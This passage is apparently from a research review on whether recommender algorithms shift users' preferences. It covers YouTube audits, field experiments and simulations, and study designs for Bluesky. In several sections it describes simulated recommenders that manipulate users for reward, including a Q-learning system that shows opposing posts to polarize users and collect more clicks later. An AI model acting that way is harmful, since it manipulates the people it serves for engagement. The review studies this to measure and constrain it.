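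Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. Their experiment is good evidence that YouTube did not push a passive viewer further right than she would have gone by choosing videos herself, but weaker evidence about how much of her viewing the recommender caused.

The design can't measure induced drift because it compares two ways of choosing under the same recommender. Suppose the sidebar lists 30 videos, six of them far right, and a viewer always clicks on one of the six. An account that picks at random from the same sidebar will watch far-right videos only a fifth of the time, so its path will be much more moderate than hers. But every far-right video she watched was recommended to her, and nobody knows what she would have watched without a recommender.

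The same problem affects the earlier panel's finding that people who watched two to four highly partisan videos close together went on to watch more of them. Using the automated accounts, the researchers found that YouTube wasn't overreacting to these bursts. After a burst of far-right videos, real people's viewing paths moved further away from the recommended ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this to mean that a burst signals a change in the viewer's preferences.

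That may be right, but it doesn't establish what changed them. If watching three far-right videos makes someone like them more, as many update rules assume, she will then watch more of them than an account with no tastes to change. We would see the same result if something a friend said had made her interested. A recommendation could also have started the burst.

### How quickly an interest fades from the recommendations

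In a second experiment, the accounts played videos from 44 far-right histories, then switched to a centrist viewer's history after either 30 or 120 videos.

After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar's recommendations were indistinguishable from those a centrist viewer would get, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The home page adjusted more slowly. Its average leaning became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90, and they faded more slowly for accounts with the longer history.

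The sidebar result fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that YouTube's recommendations depend mostly on the video currently playing. It also suggests that a simulated YouTube needs at least two recommenders, one that responds mainly to recent viewing and one that uses a longer viewing history.

The figure of 30 videos may not hold for real viewers. The accounts went through several months of viewing in two or three days, so the experiment can't show whether the home page would have adjusted after fewer videos if weeks had passed. The accounts also stopped watching far-right videos completely. Someone whose interest is fading may still click on one now and then, and each click signals to YouTube that they are still interested.

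YouTube may also know things about a person that aren't in their watch history. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that Google collects data from news sites that use its services, and that earlier studies of political bias on YouTube ignored this. A real viewer who stopped watching far-right videos but kept reading far-right websites might keep getting far-right recommendations for longer.

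### When random picks and real choices lead to different places

Some audits seemed to show that YouTube's algorithm favoured extreme videos, while the panels suggested that it wasn't the main reason people watched them. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a simulation in which both can be true.

It has 600 users, numbered from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and 600 items. Of these, 75 are far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. The utility of item $j$ to user $i$, meaning how much she values it, is

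$$m_{ij} = \gamma_j \binom{|U|}{i} \frac{B(i+\alpha_j,\ |U|-i+\beta_j)}{B(\alpha_j,\ \beta_j)},$$

where $|U|$ is the number of users and $B$ is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. The formula looks forbidding, but it just draws a curve of an item's appeal across the line of users. The settings $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine where the curve peaks and how narrow it is, and $\gamma_j$ scales its total. Far-right items have $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 1$, which concentrates nearly all their appeal among users at the right-hand end. Centre items appeal to a much wider range of people.

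The recommender doesn't know these utilities. It finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to user $i$'s, a group written $N(i)$, and gives each item the score

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \cos(s_i, s_k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \cos(s_i, s_k)}.$$

Here $\cos(s_i, s_k)$ is the similarity between two users' histories, and $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user $k$ has consumed the item and 0 otherwise. If there were only three similar users, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an item that the first and third had consumed would score 0.7. At each step the recommender offers the user 20 items she hasn't yet consumed.

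The model also needs a standard for deciding whether the recommender has amplified a topic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use relative utility, which is the share of a user's consumption that topic $q$ would have if she chose from the whole catalogue $C$ in proportion to utility:

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}.$$

Suppose a user values each far-right item at 4, each right item at 2, each centre item at 0.5 and the rest at 0. The far-right items are worth 300 to her in total, out of 650 for all items, so their relative utility is 46%. The recommender amplifies far-right content for her only if that content makes up more than 46% of what she consumes.

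In the first simulation, new users picked at random from the 20 items on offer, as a script might. For those who started with one far-right item in their history, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. Far-right items are 12.5% of the catalogue, so the share began at about the level a random recommender would produce and ended somewhat above it.

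In the second simulation, users chose items in proportion to their utility. Users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. Consumption of extreme items did not exceed their relative utility in any group of users, and on average it was lower. By this standard, the recommender limited extreme content even for people who wanted it. Those people would have a reason to subscribe to channels or arrive through links on other sites, as many of the viewers in the panels did.

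The result depends on how small a topic's audience is, not on the topic's politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give Japanese carpentry as an example of a harmless subject that might produce the same result.

They describe the model as something like an "existence proof", with the same strengths and weaknesses as Schelling's grid. It shows that the audits and panels needn't contradict each other, but they tried only one set of parameters, and the model doesn't establish that this happens on YouTube. There is also less to explain now, because they were responding to an earlier, more strongly worded version of the audit by Haroon and colleagues.

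The model can't be used to study drift because it keeps each user's utilities fixed. If choosing a far-right item raised its utility to a user, her relative utility would also rise, and she could consume more far-right content before the model counted it as amplified. A recommender could therefore shift her preferences toward far-right content and still appear to reduce how much of it she consumed.

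### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

The studies discussed so far did not change the recommendations real people saw. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a video site they had built to resemble YouTube. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments but excluded about a fifth from the analysis for taking part twice or not engaging with the videos.

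The first experiment was about gun control and the next two were about the minimum wage. After an opening video, participants chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got three. The recommendations came from YouTube's network of related videos and were not personalised. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and right after it. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

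The slanted recommendations changed what people chose. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced recommendations, and liberals chose them six points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations. Some people's viewing time changed too. Moderates who started with a liberal video on the minimum wage watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment when recommendations were slanted, while those who started with a conservative video on gun control watched for 4.9 minutes less.

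The menus could change people's choices without changing their preferences. Someone who clicked at random would pick a video on the opening side 75% of the time at the first slanted menu. Each time she switched sides, the next menu would lean toward her new side, so the figure would fall to 63%, 56% and 53% at the next three. That averages about 62%, or 12 points more than with balanced menus. The conservatives' shift was therefore about what random clicking would produce, and the liberals' was smaller. People did have some preference of their own, since in every group the share of videos they watched from their own side was four or five points higher than chance would predict.

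Policy attitudes hardly changed. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05.

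Liu and colleagues call these effects small. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the participants moving up one step on every five-point question. That would be a large effect for a 23-minute session if it lasted and built up over many sessions, but participants took the survey immediately afterwards, so the results can't show whether it would. The same comparisons showed no clear effect in the other two experiments.

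The null results are also less surprising because the treatment changed each person's viewing by only about half a video (a shift of 12 percentage points over four choices). The opening video's political leaning had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one. This suggests that the surveys could detect persuasion when people's viewing differed enough.

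The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Whether the sequence was liberal or conservative affected moderates' views, but making it increasingly extreme had no detectable effect on anyone's. The researchers also analysed transcripts of the videos from YouTube's network and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations, so real sequences would rarely become increasingly extreme as they did in this experiment.

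These results count against simulations in which a single session of slanted videos changes people's opinions substantially. They show little about whether people come to prefer such videos, because the researchers compared people's choices only while they were still choosing from different sets of videos.

### Playing news in the background

A longer experiment changed the recommendations on YouTube itself. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users for a month and analysed the 1,188 who used YouTube enough during the study. For one group, a browser extension played a news video every ten minutes in a hidden tab. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from the centre and one from the right. Users' histories therefore filled with news they hadn't chosen,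 and YouTube recommended more of it. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third saw no changes.

| Share that was news, background-news group | Week 1 (before) | Weeks 2 and 3 (during) | Week 4 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news fell from 4.2% of viewing in the first week to 3.6% in the next two weeks. The banner telling viewers that news was good for them had no significant effect, so putting news in front of them worked better.

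The experiment shows that changing recommendations can greatly affect what people watch, but not that participants acquired a taste for news. After correcting for what was on offer with the share-based choice model described earlier, their preference for news over other videos was 0.55 to 1 in the first week, 1.17 to 1 during the treatment and 0.41 to 1 afterwards. A real taste is unlikely to double and then fall below its starting point within a month. For most participants the last week fell at Christmas or New Year, which may explain part of the drop. Any background videos that the extension mistakenly recorded as the user's own viewing would have inflated the treatment figure.

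In the fourth week, the background-news group still watched more news than the group with no changes, but YouTube was also still recommending more news to them. On Spotify, the two groups' podcast listening became similar once the app treated them alike. We would expect both results if people's consumption follows their exposure and their preferences change little.

Yu and colleagues also report that recommendations affect viewing more than viewing affects recommendations. A one-point rise in the share of news recommended on one day predicted a 0.16-point rise in the share watched the next day, while a one-point rise in the share watched predicted only a 0.02-point rise in the share recommended. But the extension recorded about 52 recommendations for every video watched, so a one-point rise in recommendations represents far more videos than a one-point rise in viewing. The random assignment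 is better evidence than this comparison that recommendations matter.

The extra news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks may have been too short.

The study can also help explain why the counterfactual bots seemed to show that preferences mattered most. Before the treatment, the political videos recommended to conservatives had an average slant of 0.25, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), but those they watched averaged 0.56. Like the real people in the bot experiment, they chose videos further to one side than the average recommendation. But when the recommendations moved toward the centre during the treatment, the videos they watched did too. What people watch can therefore depend heavily on the recommendations even when they choose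 selectively among them.

### Tastes with a history

All of these studies began with adults who had probably used YouTube for years. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who had expressed more hostility toward women in a 2018 survey watched far more alternative videos in 2020. Their statistical model predicts 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for those with the highest, with a wide interval of 76 to 1,933 minutes for the second figure. YouTube had been recommending videos to these people before the 2018 survey, and Chen and colleagues say that it may have introduced some of them to such content and increased their resentment, so the attitudes may not have come first.

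The automated accounts have the same limitation, because the real histories they copied already reflected any influence of earlier recommendations. If a recommender had turned someone into a keen viewer of far-right videos in 2017, her path in 2022 would still be further right than the recommended one, and the difference would look like the effect of her own preferences.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform whose average user is served about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%, and the effects on engagement lasted for several weeks. The paper's explanation is that the recommender adapted to the intervention. The experiment measured use, not taste, but it shows how a brief change in what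 people see can affect the data a platform later uses to infer what they want.

The people most likely to have changed are also the hardest to study. Chen and colleagues invited 1,000 people with high racial and gender resentment, and only 97 installed the extension. In the nationally representative group, 778 of 2,000 did. Large existing panels avoid some of this difficulty, but the second panel, with 87,988 people, included only 17 histories in the heaviest far-right category. The panels, bots and browser extensions also covered only desktop viewing, so phone viewing is missing.

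An average can easily hide such a small group. Suppose slanted recommendations moved 0.6% of Liu and colleagues' participants halfway across the attitude scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by 0.003, but even the most sensitive of the first three experiments could reliably detect only effects of 0.02 or larger. Their results are therefore compatible with a simulation in which a recommender strongly affects one user in 200, but not with one in which it strongly affects everybody.

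A more direct test would give real YouTube users different recommenders and follow them for longer. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes a browser extension that replaces some of a person's personalised YouTube suggestions with generic ones and records which videos they click. The generic suggestions provide the alternative recommender that the panel and bot studies lack.

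## Do recommenders that plan ahead shift preferences more on real platforms?

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues described earlier, a recommender that planned ahead shifted preferences more than a myopic one, because only a system that counts future clicks gains by making users easier to satisfy. Whether the same happens with real people depends on how easily their preferences change and how long the changes last.

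### Two ways to get better at predicting clicks

Krueger and colleagues begin with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its users, as its designers intend, but also by making users' interests more predictable or by driving away people who are hard to predict. The score alone doesn't favour the method the designers intended.

A myopic system may never exploit such an opportunity, but a change in the training method can lead it to do so without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a small game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round, so always cooperating scores highest in the long run. A program trained only on its immediate score should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. But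 it often cooperated when Krueger and colleagues trained many copies side by side and kept replacing the worst with copies of the best, a method they also used in their simulated news site.

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes wrongly learned to cooperate even without this selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time, although future rewards had no weight. It usually repeated its last action, so it was mostly comparing cooperating after cooperating (which scores 0) with defecting after defecting (−0.5). This made cooperation seem better than it was, because the benefit of cooperating in one round was credited to cooperating in the next.

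On the simulated news site, selection increased drift among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones. A real recommender might also predict people too poorly to exploit its influence, although the 60% threshold applies only to this simulation. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the game but didn't work well on the news site.

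Companies may make a similar selection by hand. If a company tests several myopic recommenders for months and keeps the one whose users are most active at the end, its choice depends partly on long-run effects, including any effects on preferences. The difference between myopic and non-myopic recommenders could then be smaller on real platforms than in simulations.

### When does it pay to polarize someone?

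*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that a recommendation can change a user's interests, which affect her later clicks, and those clicks are the system's reward. If some change in her interests would raise the reward, the system has an incentive to cause it. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

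In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Under the update rule, seeing a post from the opposing side makes her more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%.

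This time, the Q-learning recommender took future clicks into account. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, even though these users seldom clicked on such posts, and after that it showed them mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users it hadn't encountered in training. With centrists, it recommended what they already liked.

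A myopic recommender that had correctly identified a user as left-wing would show her only left-wing posts, so under this rule it would never polarize her. A non-myopic recommender would get more clicks by polarizing her only if the assumed effect is strong enough. Replacing a left-wing post with a right-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, so eight replacements lose 2.4. If those eight posts raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the recommender makes up the loss within seven more posts. If her chance rises only to 50%, this takes 24 posts, and the session has only 22 left.

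On an app where people watch hundreds of videos a day, even a small change in preference would make up for the engagement lost in causing it if the change lasted, but it might not if the change wore off overnight. A recommender that plans ahead would therefore gain little from shifting preferences that barely move or soon recover. The simulation can't show whether real preferences behave this way.

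The update rule is also open to doubt. Evans and Kasirzadeh based it on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. That research was about political attitudes, but the rule changes a simulated user's chance of clicking, and Evans and Kasirzadeh use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. The Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded content raised the other side's share of the feed by about a third, with no detectable effect on polarization. Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified and recommend that future simulations stay closer to effects found in real people.

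### More clicks, for whatever reason

Companies do use recommenders that plan ahead. Evans and Kasirzadeh give Facebook as an example, and report that research on news and social media found significantly more engagement with reinforcement learning than with two other approaches. One of these, the contextual bandit, learns from each response but usually doesn't plan for later ones, so it resembles the myopic recommenders in simulations. Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others as having significantly improved real-world performance.

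Gains in engagement don't show whether users' preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that undesirable influence on preferences had yet to be measured in practice. Suppose a recommender that plans ahead raises the share of recommended videos that a viewer plays from 40% to 50%. It may have started recommending gardening videos, which she would have played half the time all along. Or it may have kept recommending true-crime videos until she played half of them, up from 40%. Her engagement is the same in both cases, but her preferences changed only in the second.

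In the polarization simulation, too, click totals alone would give little reason to suspect that the recommender was using a strategy to polarize users. Evans and Kasirzadeh compared it with a simpler recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever had the highest click rate. The simpler one got a similar number of clicks without any such strategy, although its random picks would have included a few opposing posts.

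### Giving both groups the same recommender

The test described earlier could distinguish better matching from changed preferences. Researchers would randomly assign users to a myopic or a non-myopic recommender for several months, then give everyone the same recommender and compare what the two groups choose from the same options.

In the example above, suppose both groups now see the same mix of gardening and true crime. If the non-myopic recommender had only discovered an existing interest in gardening, its group would play each kind of video as often as the other group does. If it had made people like true crime more, its group would play more true crime than the other. The remaining difference is the lasting part of the drift it induced, relative to the myopic recommender.

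Spotify's podcast experiment came close to this design, but it lasted only two weeks and compared personalised recommendations with popular ones.

Even if both groups use the same algorithm, they may see different options, because a personalised recommender works from each user's history and the groups' histories would differ after months of different recommendations. After a browser extension filled some people's YouTube histories with news, YouTube kept recommending more news to them, and on X, people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding randomly chosen videos to both groups' feeds during the follow-up and comparing how people responded to those videos. Kuaishou added random videos to users' feeds in this way for its public dataset.

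They would also need to compare the groups right after the switch and again over the following weeks, because a single late comparison could miss a change that had already faded. They would also need to track people who left, since departures can change a group's average tastes even if no individual's tastes have changed.

### How Google measured what people learn about advertisements

Google has used this design to study advertisements on its search page. People who see many poor advertisements may learn to ignore them (Google calls this "ads blindness"), while people who see good ones may become more willing to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured these changes.

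Suppose, with invented figures, that Google shows one group extra advertisements for three months. That group clicks on 2.0% of the advertisements it sees, while a group shown the usual number clicks on 2.5%. Part of the gap may be because the extra advertisements are less relevant. Google then shows both groups the usual advertisements. If the first group now clicks on 2.3% and the second still clicks on 2.5%, the remaining gap of 0.2 percentage points comes from what people learned during the three months.

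Running the original comparison for longer wouldn't isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of the extra advertisements can change with the season or with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found that even small changes of this kind could hide the learning, and they say it was "basically impossible" to correct for them with a statistical model.

The follow-up gives no results until the treatment ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison. Each day, they served the new version to a fresh random sample of browsers that had almost always received the old one, and compared these with browsers that had received the new version throughout. Both groups received the same version that day, so any difference in clicking came from the versions they had received earlier.

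This daily comparison would be harder to use with a personalised recommender. A newly assigned user's history would come from the old recommender, so the new one would probably show her different items than it showed long-term users.

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number of advertisements or the way Google ranked them. In each case, people's average willingness to click moved toward a new level and settled there. Exponential curves fitted the results reasonably well. Such curves have the form

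$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1-e^{-kt}\right),$$

where $L(t)$ is the change after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is the change once people have finished adjusting, and $k$ is the speed of learning. The same speed worked for all ten changes.

The earlier update rule that pulls users back toward their starting taste produces a curve of the same shape, whereas Jiang and colleagues' simulated interests went to extremes. The Google result is therefore some evidence for update rules under which people's responses settle. But it describes group averages, and a smooth average could hide many people who changed abruptly at different times. Clicking on an advertisement is also very different from choosing what to watch for an evening.

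The experiments assigned treatments to cookies, the small files that identify a browser, rather than to people. Someone who deletes their cookies appears as a new user, so the results could reflect only how people behave in browsers that keep cookies for a long time. Hohnhold and colleagues consider this unlikely because ad quality predicted how people's clicking changed, and an error caused by cookies shouldn't depend on ad quality. They also checked that larger changes in treatment had larger effects.

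*Focus on the Long-Term* reports that the changes depended on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of each advertisement and the quality of the page it linked to. This suggests that people had learned what to expect from Google's advertisements, much as Aridor and colleagues' simulated viewers learned which films they would enjoy. The follow-up design detects any lasting change in what people choose, but it can't distinguish a change in expectations from a change in taste.

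Google's response to the findings also suggests that planning ahead can be good for users. In 2011 it changed its ranking to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Optimizing only for immediate clicks would not have justified either change. A recommender that plans ahead could similarly shift people's choices by earning their trust, so a larger shift wouldn't by itself show manipulation.

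Large platforms already keep some users out of experiments for long periods. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes one such group at Facebook, which the company uses to measure the combined effect of those experiments over time. Such a group allows a long-term comparison with other users, but while its feed differs from theirs, its choices can't show whether preferences have changed.

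### Running the experiment on Bluesky

Outside researchers can't assign YouTube's users to a new recommender on YouTube's servers, but they can do something similar on Bluesky. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run experiments on social networks that let outsiders replace some of their parts, which on Bluesky include the feed, the app and the services that label posts.

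When someone opens a custom feed on Bluesky, the network sends their identifier to a server run by the feed's creator, and the server returns a ranked list of posts. Researchers could run such a server to carry out the design described above. It would rank posts with a myopic recommender for half of the users and a non-myopic one for the other half, then switch everyone to the same recommender after a few months. Bluesky's public data would show users' likes, reposts and follows. The researchers could also give users a modified version of the app that records which posts they see and how long they spend reading.

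Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe a method but don't report a trial. Their worked example, an experiment on warning labels for misinformation, would require researchers to rebrand the app, replace Bluesky's own data collection, run their own servers and obtain each participant's consent.

An existing feed suggests that people would use one built by academics. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed that collects posts about research papers from the accounts a user follows. It averaged 1,029 users a day between March and September 2025, none of them recruited through payment or advertising. About half of those who had seen all the consent notices hardly returned after the first week, but the rest used it almost as much after 16 weeks as in the second week. Greenwood and Garg propose using such feeds for randomised experiments, and a trial lasting several months looks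 feasible if a similar share of users stay.

However, a thousand users are too few to detect a small effect. With 500 people in each group and one measurement per person, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.12 found for political views on X. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 12,500 people in total. A non-myopic recommender also needs a lot of data to learn how today's recommendation affects next month's clicks, and a thousand people might not provide enough for it to learn that shifting preferences increases later clicks. If the experiment then found no drift, that might be because the recommender had not learned to shift preferences, rather than because people's preferences are stable.

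Participants would also have to opt in. They could switch to other Bluesky feeds at any time, which would reduce the difference between the groups. The groups could affect each other too. If the non-myopic feed led its users to repost more angry posts, people in the other group who followed them might see those posts.

Unlike a simulation, an experiment on Bluesky with enough users could show that a recommender that plans ahead can shift what real people choose. It couldn't show how much TikTok or YouTube shifts preferences, because their recommenders choose from different content and learn from far more people. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the Bluesky trial described earlier, included a feed designed to mimic the ranking on major platforms, but such a feed may lack whatever makes the platforms' own rankings influential.

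X has published its recommendation algorithm, so outsiders can study it, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that outsiders can't run a modified version inside X. Browser extensions can rearrange or replace what a closed platform shows, but they can't retrain its recommender to plan further ahead. Only the company can do that, and outside researchers would need its permission to assign users to the original and retrained recommenders and compare their choices afterwards.

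## Which assumptions make simulated drift too large or too small?

Until a platform runs the experiment just described, we have to judge drift simulations by what they leave out. Most omit some combination of users' boredom, their friends, search engines, rival sites and the people who make the content. Some of these omissions exaggerate induced drift and others understate it, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

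### Users who never tire of a topic

In the worked example with an A-only recommender, the user accepts topic A for 100 rounds without getting bored, whereas real people do get bored. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) describes users who are satisfied at first and then increasingly tired of repeated content, but gives no figure for how fast this happens.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, turn boredom into a formula. Each topic has a base appeal $b$ and a satiation level $s_t$, which rises when the user gets the topic and fades when she doesn't. Leaving out random noise,

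$$s_{t+1} = \gamma(s_t + u_t), \qquad \text{appeal}_t = b - \lambda s_t,$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if she got the topic in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is the share of satiation that carries over, and $\lambda$ sets how much it lowers the appeal.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the base appeal is 2.75 for topic A and 2 for topic B. A myopic recommender filling three slots shows A twice, for 2.75 and 2.25. A's appeal has then fallen to 2, the same as B's, so either choice for the third slot gives a total of 7. Showing A, B, A gives 2.75 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.25, because A's appeal recovers while B is shown. Planning ahead leads to more variety here, whereas in the simulations described earlier it rewarded pushing users toward one kind of content. When all topics are equally appealing and equally tiring, even a myopic recommender rotates through them, and no other plan does better.

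Leaving out satiation tends to make drift too large, because the simulated user keeps rewarding repeated content that a bored person would skip. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this error. The rebounding-bandits result is a theorem, not a measurement, and the comics experiment, in which readers seemed to prefer a mixed order, lasted less than half an hour.

A defender can reply that boredom is temporary and may hide a growing change in taste. In the example, a long run of A brings satiation to 1. If the same run had also raised A's base appeal from 2.75 to 3.15, its appeal immediately afterwards would be 2.15. After two rounds without A, it would be 2.90, above the original 2.75. So satiation can slow drift without preventing it, and a researcher who tested this user straight after the run would conclude that her taste for A had fallen when it had risen.

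### Items from friends, search and other sites

Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, argues that a simulation will overestimate a recommender's influence if simulated users can't find items without it. A real user may hear about a book from a friend and then look it up with a search engine. Many simulations leave out such routes or represent them all by mixing in a few random items. Chaney cites an observational study of Bing and Amazon data, which estimated that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably have happened without recommendations.

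Under the earlier update rule, a figure like that could reduce simulated drift. With $r = 0.01$, an A-only recommender that supplies everything a user consumes raises her weight on A from 0.60 to 0.85 in 100 rounds. If it supplies only a quarter of what she consumes, and the rest comes from sources that deliver A 60% of the time regardless of her preferences, her weight reaches 0.66 in the same period and can never exceed 0.70.

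The limit disappears if she finds the other three-quarters herself by following her current taste. Her weight then reaches 0.69 after 100 rounds and 0.97 after 1,000. In this model, a friend with different interests limits the drift, but a search box only delays it because she searches for more of what she has come to like.

The Amazon figure is a poor guide to TikTok's main feed, where the app picks every video. Outside sources may not be independent of recommenders, since a friend who mentions a book may have found it through one.

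*Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (2020) argues that leaving out what users discover elsewhere allows the recommender's effect to be studied in isolation. This is a reasonable way to compare two recommenders, but it estimates the effect on a person who gets everything from the recommender. Applying that estimate to anyone else requires knowing how much they get from other places. Chaney suggests drawing each simulated user's options from several sources and favouring those that have proved relevant to that user, but every source then needs its own model and assumptions.

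### Users who can't leave

Simulated users usually stay until the simulation ends. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's polarization simulation, the recommender can make up for the clicks it loses early on only because a left-wing user stays for all 30 posts, no matter how many she ignores.

Suppose she might instead close the app after any post she doesn't click. The click rates below come from the earlier example, in which eight right-wing posts raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing one from 40% to 75%. The chances of leaving are invented.

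| Chance of leaving after each ignored post | Expected clicks, left-wing posts throughout | Expected clicks, eight right-wing posts first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Polarizing the user raises clicks by 44% if she can't leave, and by about 18% if she has a 10% chance of leaving after each post she ignores. If that chance is 20%, polarizing her no longer raises clicks, so a recommender that had learned how likely she was to leave would not polarize her.

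People do change platforms in response to what they see, though not always in the direction this example might suggest. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports the six-week experiment mentioned earlier, in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. People spent less time on those sites and more on platforms that the extension didn't change. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content drew people in by making them curious. The possibility that users will leave may therefore restrain a recommender that bores them, but do little to restrain one that shows them posts they find hard to ignore.

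Researchers can easily let simulated users leave the platform, and a recommender rewarded for long-run use would then lose reward each time it drove one away. Measuring how readily real people leave is harder. People who leave may also switch to another platform with a similar recommender, in which case the simulation would show their drift ending when it had continued on the new platform.

### Rankings with no moderation

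Simulated recommenders often rank items by predicted response and do nothing else. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes a longer process on real platforms, which remove clearly illegal content, select candidate posts, rank them and then insert advertisements.

Companies also change a ranking when they dislike its results. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke angry responses, had been the part of the algorithm that predicts whether a user will reply to a post. X then gave this prediction 15 times more weight for friends' posts, which Bier said reduced ragebait about tenfold. His statement included no data, but if he is right, a simulation of the earlier ranking would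 now overstate exposure to such posts by about the same factor. Meta's emergency measures in 2020 were a similar correction with a smaller estimated effect.

Deliberately varying recommendations has much the same effect as the independent sources in the earlier example. If a platform ensures that no more than 70% of what a user watches is about topic A, her weight on A can't rise above 0.70 under that update rule, even if the ranking would otherwise have filled her feed with it.

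These corrections matter most for content that embarrasses the company. Few companies would intervene if users drifted from football to cookery, so leaving moderation out of a simulation makes little difference for most topics. A simulation without moderation is also useful for studying what the ranking would do if the company stopped correcting it.

### Creators who never adapt

A simulation with a fixed catalogue can make drift too small, because real creators see which of their posts do well and may make more like them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Because this effect is separate from persuasion, Clementson argues, mixed evidence on short-term persuasion doesn't rule out serious harm.

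Suppose hostile posts make up 10% of what people write, and an algorithm doubles their share in the feed to 20%. A simulation with a fixed catalogue would put the algorithm's effect at 10 percentage points. But if creators respond by writing more hostile posts, until these make up 15% of new posts, the algorithmic feed becomes 30% hostile and the chronological feed 15%. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a 15-point difference. The full increase, compared with a platform that had never used the algorithm, is 20 points, because the chronological feed has also risen from 10% to 15%.

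Hostile posts do seem to get more engagement. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements.

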